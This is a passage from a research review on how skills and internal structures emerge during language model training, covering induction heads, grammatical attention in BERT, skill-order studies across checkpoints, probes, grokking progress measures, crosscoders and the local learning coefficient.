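A simple calculation shows why. Let the strengths of the three parts be a, b and c, with their product as the output and 1 as the target. While the output is small, each part grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, they follow dw/dt = w² and reach 1 after 99 units of time, ignoring the slowdown near the target. If we fix one of them at 1, the other two follow dw/dt = w and take ln 100, or about 4.6 units. If we fix two, the last follows dw/dt = 1 and takes about 1 unit. Fixing any one part saves the same amount of time, so the saving doesn't show that the part would naturally form first or that the model could learn it easily.

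*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) trained another small model, a simplified two-layer transformer, on artificial text and froze different parts for the first 300 iterations. The model had to learn the output matrix, which turns attended tokens into predictions, before its attention could improve. It could learn this matrix while its attention was still spread almost evenly over the text. It also learned the second layer's matching more easily before it learned the first layer's previous-token attention than after. In this model, the output matrix fits the definition of a stepping stone better than the previous-token head does.

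An induction circuit may be able to form without help from the rest of the model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction circuit. With the other 16 removed, the circuit formed just as quickly or slightly faster.

A direct test would give one group of models an independent reason to learn a previous-token head, keep everything else equal, and see whether they learn induction sooner. Howe's trap language comes close, but it wasn't built for that comparison. In an earlier version with more patterns to learn from the previous token, the models failed to learn induction within the training budget. Howe suspects the two kinds of learning compete. If so, an independent reason to learn a previous-token head could even delay induction.

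Some evidence suggests that other training can help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial data, either nested brackets or rows of cells, before training them on ordinary text. Across four seeds, these models tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier than models trained only on text, even counting the extra tokens from the artificial data. The artificial data did not consistently help with numbered lists, and nobody showed that it worked by creating previous-token heads.

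The induction circuit clearly depends on previous-token information, and supplying that information can make the circuit form sooner. We don't yet know whether a previous-token head that forms naturally reduces the total training needed, so the evidence doesn't support calling it a stepping stone in the strict sense.

### Grammar in masked language models

Researchers have intervened on one other attention structure throughout training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They measured this structure by checking how often the attention patterns linked a word to the one it grammatically depends on.

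The structure appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, during a steep fall in loss. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair (chance is 50%). Both changes remained sharp when measured with continuous scores.

To test whether the structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

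| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing this attention structure throughout training removed the sudden gain in grammar, which shows that the normal gain depends on it. The model still scored well above chance, so it handled some of the sentences in other ways. The experiment doesn't show that the structure had to come first, because a model kept from attending to related words is also at a disadvantage during the test.

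The effect of temporary suppression depended on when the penalty was removed. Suppressing the structure briefly made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty was gone. The final loss was also slightly lower, though this advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing the structure for longer prevented its usual sudden rise, even after the penalty was removed. By then the model had adopted a different strategy, which produced its own drop in loss at around step 6,000. Removing the penalty in the middle of that drop gave the worst results.

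An early structure can therefore be necessary for a later gain and still compete with other useful learning. Rewarding the structure from the start improved the loss early in training but left the model worse by the end.

### Beyond small models and copying

The clearest results come from small models. Howe ran controlled experiments on two-layer transformers and tested public models with at most a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion. Induction heads also form in larger models, but Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that they account for most of those models' in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues also note later work in which different heads, called function vector heads, perform tasks that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples.

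Copying is unusual because one attention pattern provides most of the answer. Once a head has found an earlier occurrence of the current token, the model only has to repeat the token that followed it. Solving an equation or finding a flaw in a program takes further computation, so the right attention pattern might not be the last part the model learns.

Baherwani and colleagues found that even for copying, the right answer became likely at different points in training for different prompts in the same model. In Pythia models with 410 million parameters, the 16 most influential heads for two such prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The prompts relied on some of the same heads, but success on one doesn't show when the model learned to copy in general.

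A capability can also weaken after it appears. The smallest Pythia model that Howe tested reached an induction score of 0.93 early in training, then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so a warning system would have to keep measuring after the score first rises.

Developers of large models face a further difficulty because they usually train each model only once. Howe recommends training additional models that cannot acquire the capability, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason, to see how often the precursor is a false warning. This works only for capabilities with a known precursor, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern do not have one yet.

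## The order in which skills appear across training checkpoints

Even for a capability with no known internal precursor, researchers can test simpler skills at each checkpoint to see whether models learn the parts of a task before the whole.

Liu and colleagues used their suite of 91 small tasks to test their hypothesis that models acquire skills in a stable order, simple ones before combinations of them, although nobody arranges the training text that way. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite tasks, which chain simple operations together. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING" by adding "-ing" and capitalizing every letter. The prompt demonstrates the task, and only an exact answer counts.

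One study compared about 20 training checkpoints from each of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four Pythia models, four OLMo models, Amber and Crystal. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic came later still.

### How far the models agree

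Emergence here means passing 80% accuracy. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models' skills emerged averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber's training data was mostly natural language and Crystal's leaned towards code.

Models can learn skills in the same order even if the skills don't depend on one another. Under the quantization model, for example, this would happen if each skill were equally common in every model's training text.

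The correlation also depends on whether the models fail to learn the same tasks, because Liu and colleagues tie all unlearned tasks for last place. If two models failed to learn the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 such tasks, it would be about 0.69.

The result depends heavily on the definition of emergence. The researchers also tried relative thresholds, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on the task. The table covers the 36 pairs among nine of the models.

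| A skill has emerged when accuracy first reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds mix up competence and failure. Suppose a weak model never gets more than 10% of translations right, while a strong one reaches 90%. Half of the best score is 5% for the weak model, which it might reach early by copying words that are the same in both languages, and 45% for the strong one. Reaching the threshold then represents a different level of skill in each model. The correlations fit this explanation. With the threshold at half of each model's best score, two small Pythia models still agreed closely (0.87), but the correlation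 between one of them and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model fell to 0.09.

The tie for last place among unlearned tasks probably matters too. A relative threshold gives a date to any task on which a model ever scores above zero, so it removes most of the shared group of unlearned tasks. Fixed thresholds tend to give late dates to tasks that models never do very well. The models may therefore share a ranking of the tasks by difficulty more than a timetable for when learning on each one begins.

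### Composite tasks and their parts

According to Liu and colleagues, composites emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, the composite came before one of its parts. In the other three, the strong inversions, it came before both.

The share of 71% is hard to interpret precisely because the paper does not define a case. The 76 cases can't be combinations of one composite, one part and one model, because there would be several hundred of those. The number 76 is twice the number of composites, but a case can't be a single composite–part pair either, since the strong inversions involve two parts.

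Some of the 54 may also agree with the hypothesis only because the composite never emerged, and so couldn't emerge too early. Twelve of the composites end by reversing a word, such as turning "run" into "gninnur", and the models usually scored zero on these throughout training.

All three strong inversions involve picking out a first letter. The test materials suggest that the simple task may measure this skill poorly. Its example asks for the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composite tasks use single words. A model could learn to pick out the first letter of a word before it can do the same for a sentence.

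The other possibility is that the model skips a step and still gets the answer. One composite task asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. Its example is "hello", which translates to "hola". Both words begin with "h", so a model could answer correctly without translating.

### Why composites would come later anyway

A composite task, like a long answer scored by exact match, counts as correct only if every step is correct. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time. To reach 80% on the composite, it needs about 89% on each step. The composite would therefore cross an 80% threshold later than its parts even if practising the parts separately did not speed up learning the combination.

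Combining skills can also be difficult in itself. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models that had learned new operations in addition to familiar ones. Accuracy on combinations was almost always significantly lower than it would be if errors in each step were independent, even when the researchers kept only operations the models performed reliably. Order also mattered. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached 90% in 102 of 108 test settings when the new operation was written first, but in only 82 when the familiar one was.

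*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on school maths and followed up correct answers with a small change to the problem or an extra step. The model phi-2 multiplied two fractions correctly 57% of the time. Its success rate fell to 8% when it also had to answer the follow-up questions correctly, such as multiplying the result by a third fraction. If each answer had an independent 57% chance of being right, the model would get two in a row right 32% of the time and three in a row 19% of the time.

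Composites are harder than simple tasks, so they should usually appear after unrelated simple tasks as well as after their own parts. A fair test would compare how often a composite follows its parts with how often it follows unrelated simple tasks about as hard as those parts. Liu and colleagues report the 54 cases without this comparison. The parity experiment described earlier separates difficulty from dependence much better, because researchers replaced a composite with an equally complicated one that shared no bits with the other tasks.

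Inversions, in which a composite skill appears before one of its parts, don't rule out that the part helped the model learn the composite. A part can reduce the training needed for the composite long before the model scores 80% on the part alone. The expected order doesn't establish that the part helped, either.

### Predicting a composite's learning curve

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that look similar inside a model have similar learning curves. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the model's activations at the last token of prompts it answers correctly. For most of the models, they averaged the output of one layer, and for the largest, the output of a few influential attention heads.

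They then left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy from the other tasks. The similarity between tasks i and j, with function vectors v_i and v_j, is

K_ij = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The predicted accuracy of the missing composite c at time t is

â_c(t) = k_cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y_t.

Here y_t lists the other tasks' accuracies at that time, k_c lists their similarities to the missing composite, and λ is a small constant that limits overfitting. The prediction is a weighted combination of the other tasks' accuracies, with weights that depend on the function vectors and stay fixed throughout training.

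The method covered 26 composite tasks, after the researchers discarded tasks whose scores barely changed. Each model's average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match in shape, and the typical error was 7 to 20 percentage points. The OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters had an R² of 0.99 and an error of under 2 points for translating French into English in capital letters. The R² was only 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

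When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, error rose in every model, from an average of about 11 points to 24. Average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and it rose in two models. This R² is a squared correlation, so it doesn't change if a predicted curve is too high by the same amount throughout. The predictions from simple tasks therefore seem to have roughly the right shape but the wrong level.

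Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks share something beyond their parts. That could be the difficulty of combining steps. But the full set also contains tasks very similar to the missing one, such as the same translation in lower case, and removing those would make any prediction worse.

The method fills in a missing curve rather than forecasting a new capability. It needs the other tasks' scores at each point in training and prompts that the model can already answer correctly. It also doesn't show that learning one task caused progress on another, since two tasks with similar function vectors could improve together because of a shared outside cause.

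### From word frequencies to longer phrases

A much larger set of checkpoints shows a regular order in ordinary next-word prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to a word with probabilities based on how often the word occurs overall and how often it follows the preceding one, two, three or four words.

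The models' predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then counts based on one preceding word, and so on up to four. The researchers also trained models of three architectures, two of which were not transformers, on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

At its peak, a weighted sum of word frequency, four-word context and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. This share fell later in training, most of all in the largest models, but never below half. The larger models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this later stage.

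Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce these phases. That would explain why the order is so stable. But longer phrases are also rarer, so a model needs more text to learn them whether or not the shorter ones help. As models' predictions came to match the counts of longer phrases, they moved away from the counts of shorter ones. The early predictions may be approximations that models later replace, though only partly, since the models continued to give common words too much probability.

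### Mathematics and word forms

Mishra and colleagues compared a model's progress with the US school curriculum. They wrote problems for 44 curriculum standards, from kindergarten to eighth grade, and tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. After 28,000 steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, two first-grade standards involving short word problems were also among its best, but even its score on the kindergarten skill was only 37%. A sixth-grade skill, working out squares and cubes, began to appear about halfway through training.

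Pythia passed 30% on only seven of the 44 standards by the end of training, so this is weak evidence for a general order. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes later results from OLMo checkpoints, where maths skills again tended to appear in an order that correlates with the curriculum, although the model saw most of its data jumbled.

A sixth-grade skill appeared early, which suggests that difficulty affects the order more than the school sequence does. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 78% accuracy on sixth-grade problems, 70% on fourth-grade problems and 59% on fifth-grade problems. Early in training, Pythia often repeated the question instead of answering it, which may also have delayed several skills at once.

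The order in which models learn word forms and meanings depends on the measure. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked whether models preferred correct forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia, this preference began to develop by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. They tracked meaning by measuring how closely word embeddings matched those in the final checkpoint. This similarity began to rise only after a billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They conclude that models learn word forms before meanings.

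But similarity to the final checkpoint shows when the embeddings stop changing, and a model may use meanings long before that. The embeddings levelled off at around 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens, and at around 2 trillion of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the OLMo-3 dataset. Both points are about a third of the total, so the measure may partly reflect the length of training. Michaelov and colleagues instead measured the link between a word's probability and how well its meaning fits the context. They found this link within the first 10 to 100 steps, or roughly 20 to 200 million tokens for Pythia. By that measure, sensitivity to meaning begins at about the same time as the preference for correct word forms.

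### Noisy curves and changing data

Scores on larger benchmarks are often less orderly. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, tests saved checkpoints on knowledge, question answering, maths and coding. Knowledge and question-answering scores generally rose, at rates that varied by benchmark. Maths and coding scores improved at different stages of training, with larger short-term swings. *ZGCM-1* presents these curves as a description of one run and doesn't infer a universal trend from them.

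The second stage of training also used different data, with a larger share of code and maths than the first and a new set of reasoning texts. If a model's maths improves after such a change, the new data may be the reason.

Noise makes the date of emergence less reliable, especially on short tests. The basic arithmetic test in the 91-task suite has only ten questions. A model that would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% on a ten-question test. The first success sets the date, so a lucky score makes a skill appear too early. Requiring three successful checkpoints in a row reduces this problem but delays the date for skills that fluctuate near the threshold.

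### Training on logic before language

Changing what a model learns first tests more directly whether the order matters. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a transformer with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The logic data consisted of derivations built from 247 rules, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and "P". The model had to write each step given the premises, the previous steps and the conclusion to reach.

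Three comparison models had the same design. One started directly on text, and the other two began with about the same amount of different symbolic data. The researchers tested all four on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Training before text | Final accuracy on the 17 tasks | Final perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
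| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 |

The model that began with logic reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model trained only on text, a reduction far larger than the 2.5 billion tokens of logic it was trained on first. Its lead was clearest on word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. Its perplexity was only about 1% better, and the model that began with brackets reached the same perplexity but gained much less on the tasks. On BLiMP, a test of grammar using sentence pairs, all four models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed close together.

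The size of the advantage is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues ran each full experiment only once, and earlier studies found large differences between seeds on some tasks. They also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training had reached 80%, so a task that only the text-trained model had learned would be missing. That model finished at 77.3%, so it must have reached 80% earlier and then fallen back below it. The figure of 36 billion tokens therefore depends on when a fluctuating score first reached 80%.

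If the gain holds up, logic training passes part of the test for a stepping stone, because the model can learn logic separately and doing so reduces the total training needed later. But before training the model on text, Cheng and colleagues kept only its middle layers and discarded those that turn symbols into activations and back. The model therefore could not read or write derivations when language training began. It may have reused a general operation, such as keeping track of which symbol stands for what. Or the logic data may have left the weights in a state from which any language skill is easier to learn.

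There is some evidence of such a general change. During logic training, the model's weights became increasingly concentrated in a few directions, and its activations on text remained more compact than those of the other models. Removing 40% of its weights reduced its average accuracy on the tasks by 14%, compared with 25% for the model trained only on text.

Sorting and set operations did not improve final accuracy, so extra symbolic training isn't enough by itself. For now, it is safer to conclude that logic training gives the model better initial weights for learning from text, not that the model relies on the logical skill itself. Researchers could test this by starting another model from weights that are equally concentrated but point in random directions. If that model learned as quickly, the logical skill would be unnecessary. If it didn't, they could look for particular circuits that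 survive from the logic stage and remove them before training on text begins.

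## What internal measurements show before behaviour changes

Tests of a model's answers miss anything it has learned but does not yet use to answer. Networks learning parity made this kind of progress, and Parley's probes could decode hidden grammar symbols from a transformer's activations. Researchers have looked for similar signs inside language models by comparing checkpoints.

### Probes at successive checkpoints

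Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model starts to represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher runs several hundred labelled prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet", through one checkpoint and records the activations h at the last word. The researcher then fits a linear probe, which is a set of weights w and a constant b, so that w·h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's own weights. The researcher tests the probe on nouns left out of the fitting, then fits a new one at the next checkpoint. An early example is *Probing Across Time* (2021), which probed RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, throughout its training.

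A probe's high score can mislead because the probe learns from labelled examples, and a powerful probe may learn the task itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes scored about as well on random baselines as on real representations of language. A simpler probe reduces this risk but may miss information the model stores in a more complicated form.

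The model may also make no use of the property. For example, its activations might reveal whether a sentence has an even number of words because it tracks position, even if nothing later in the model depends on whether the number is even.

Researchers can check whether the probe has learned the task on its own by fitting it to an untrained model, to random numbers or to shuffled labels. If the probe still does well, its score is weak evidence about what training has added. To find out whether the model uses the property, they have to change or remove it inside the model and see whether the model's answer changes.

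In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) probed Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment. They penalised complicated probes. Probe scores began to improve at about step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. Accuracy on science questions started to improve at about the same time, so the probes gave no clear advance warning. The comparison is loose, though, because the questions don't test the properties the probes measured.

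### Information that the answers do not show

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how well Pythia-6.9B's activations distinguish singular from plural subjects with how well the model chooses the matching verb. They gave it prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, a probe on the last layer's activations identified singular and plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's verb preference was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers stayed near chance.

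The gap is possible because the model and the probe use the activations differently. The model turns its last activations into predictions with a readout, or unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. A token's score is its row multiplied by the activations, so the model prefers "are" only if

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0.

Suppose the hidden state h is (3, 1) for plural subjects and (3, −1) for singular ones, and the output row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.5, 0). Both kinds of subject then score 1.5, so the model always prefers "are", even though a probe can separate them perfectly by using the second number in h.

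The readout also changes a great deal early in training. In three sizes of Pythia, He and colleagues found that it reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. To see whether the readout lagged behind the rest of the model, they combined activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. Given step-256 activations from Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 readout predicted ordinary text much better than the step-256 readout did, lowering the loss by 1.5.

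The evidence is less clear for subject number. None of the readouts from intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the step-512 activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so a slow readout may explain only part of the delay. The activations probably had to change too.

He and colleagues also trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They compared a probe's predictions of how common the next token would be with the model's own. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the readout's normal learning rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each setting had only one run. The readout also made up about 42% of these models' weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning speed may matter less in larger models. Still, an early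 gain on a test can reflect a change in how the model expresses information it already had.

Probes don't always start to improve before the model's output does. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia-1.4B a list of names, each paired with a task, and asked for the task that went with one of them. In one analysis, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the model's accuracy reached 61%. They detected no difference in when the two began to rise, though the probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint.

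They also took the prompts that the model got wrong and pushed its activations in a chosen direction. The table shows how many wrong answers this corrected.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Pushed towards the right answer | Pushed towards the probe's answer | Pushed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

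By step 8,000, the later layers could turn the right signal into the right answer. This doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on the same signal when it answers correctly.

Even when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the information may have reached the model's output scores. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and each is correct half the time. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always answers A because A scores higher, but the correct answer can be worked out from B's score every time. On the questions the final checkpoint got wrong, Ravulapalli and Chadha could not detect any advantage in decoding the last activations rather than the answer scores.

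### Grokking and progress measures

A probe is easier to interpret when researchers know how the model computes its answer. They have worked this out for some small networks that show grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early but fails on new ones until much later.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

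The finished network adds by rotation, much as turning a clock's hand by a hours and then by b hours shows their sum. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a as the angle 2πka/113. It combines the angles for a and b using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then receives a score of roughly

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when c is the right remainder. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right one. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above about 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss by 70%.

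They used the five frequencies to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only these frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
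| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorises the training pairs. The rotation circuit then grows for about 8,000 passes while accuracy on new pairs hardly changes. That accuracy jumps when the network loses its memorised answers. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, drives this change because rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

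Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only after studying the finished network. Calculating them during training would have required knowing in advance that the network would use rotation, and which five of the 56 possible frequencies it would settle on. Even with both measures, the researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues nevertheless regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures so far.

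Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a measure that doesn't require knowing the final algorithm. They trained small networks on the same kind of addition, with 31 instead of 113. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to each network's features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on new pairs. In all 20 runs, this layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The training loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on new pairs rose.

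A developer could calculate this measure during training. But these networks used an unusual training rule that makes every update the same length, apart from weight decay, so their weights kept changing even when the loss was flat. Under ordinary training, the time between the change in this measure and the change in behaviour might be different.

In both studies, the precursor is an early form of the capability itself, such as the growing weights in a parity network, rather than an intermediate skill that leads to it.

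### Features across checkpoints

Researchers can't write down the algorithm behind most language skills, but they can search for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features, such as plural nouns. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used this method in *The Birth of Knowledge* and found clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features appeared. However, autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce different dictionaries, so it is hard to follow one feature through training.

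A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints. On each token, feature i has one strength f_i, which all the checkpoints share, and a separate direction d_i^t for each checkpoint t. The crosscoder learns to make

activations at checkpoint t ≈ b^t + Σ_i f_i · d_i^t,

where b^t is a constant for that checkpoint. A penalty discourages it from using many features at once. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero, so the length of the direction shows when the feature is present.

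In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models had mostly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Some features appeared abruptly and others grew slowly.

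In the smaller model, most of the new features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted until the end would be present at 21 of the 32, or about 66%, which is the maximum. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features, and a language model had judged their complexity.

Ge and colleagues also tested which features mattered for three tasks. One was choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and which feature was most influential changed during training. Across checkpoints, removing a few dozen important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features restored it.

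In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) examined how features replace one another. They compared checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across three checkpoints. The table gives some of these shares for Pythia.

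| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then barely changed. The features behind its answers kept changing, generally from ones for particular words and word endings to ones for broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, shared features gradually replaced separate ones for English, French and other languages, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

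Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, so they checked the estimates by removing important features one at a time. The two methods mostly agreed on which checkpoint relied more on a feature, with rank correlations usually above 0.9.

These removals don't show whether the broader features could have formed without the narrower ones.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can also look for stages in training without identifying any features, by using the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change before the loss gets noticeably worse. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases, where λ is the coefficient.

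For example, if a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε for weights between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly, as ε^¼, so λ is ¼. A smaller λ means the weights can vary more while the loss stays low, and in this sense the model is simpler.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of their two-layer language model. They used the points where its curve levelled off as the boundaries between the stages described earlier, from word pairs to induction. The coefficient therefore showed when the model's internal structure and behaviour were changing.

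A sceptic could explain the same stages by a few ordinary dependencies between skills. The model had only about three million parameters. It needed to use word position before it could learn many common phrases, and information about the previous token before it could perform induction. Each skill would improve along an S-shaped curve once the parts it needed were in place, so the stages would be only roughly separate.

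A large model probably learns many more skills, spread over far more of its weights, so its stages of learning might be hard to tell apart. The coefficient could still suggest which parts of training to examine, but it doesn't identify what the model has learned and can't show that one stage made the next possible.

### Hidden structure learned in parts

Artificial tasks make it easier to describe each stage. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer with about two million parameters on a game called Alchemy, in which potions change a stone's colour, size, shape and reward value. Each round has eight possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and three pairs of opposite potions. One potion in each pair moves the stone along one direction of the cube, and the other moves it back.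 In one experiment, the model saw the effects of two pairs and had to work out the third.

Without the third pair, the cube falls into two halves with four stones each, and the answer is always in the other half from the starting stone. The model's accuracy is therefore the product of three probabilities:

P(one of the eight stones) × P(correct half, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct half).

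Within about 100 passes through the data, the model had learned to choose one of the round's eight stones, out of 108 in the whole game. It then learned to identify the correct stone within the correct half before it could reliably choose the half. It had found a shortcut, using a stone's reward value to help identify its three neighbours on the cube. Two of those neighbours are in the wrong half, so the shortcut temporarily made the model choose the correct half less often than chance. Overall accuracy rose in steps, although the model got worse at one part of the task as it improved at another.

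Saha and colleagues also froze one transformer layer at a time at different points in training. Freezing a layer soon after the model had learned to choose among the eight stones substantially delayed its learning of the remaining parts, and in some cases it never learned them. Freezing the same layer late enough made no noticeable difference. Learning the later parts therefore required further changes across several layers. The experiment doesn't show that these parts depended on what the model had learned first, because freezing a layer blocks everything it might still learn.

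### How often a precursor proved necessary

| Measurement | Did it change before behaviour? | Intervention | Evidence that the model needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation circuit (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes | Removed its frequencies | Yes, in the finished network |
| Refitted output layer (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan) | Yes | None | None |
| Subject number (He and colleagues) | Yes | Swapped readouts | None |
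| Linguistic properties (van der Wal and colleagues) | At about the same time | None | None |
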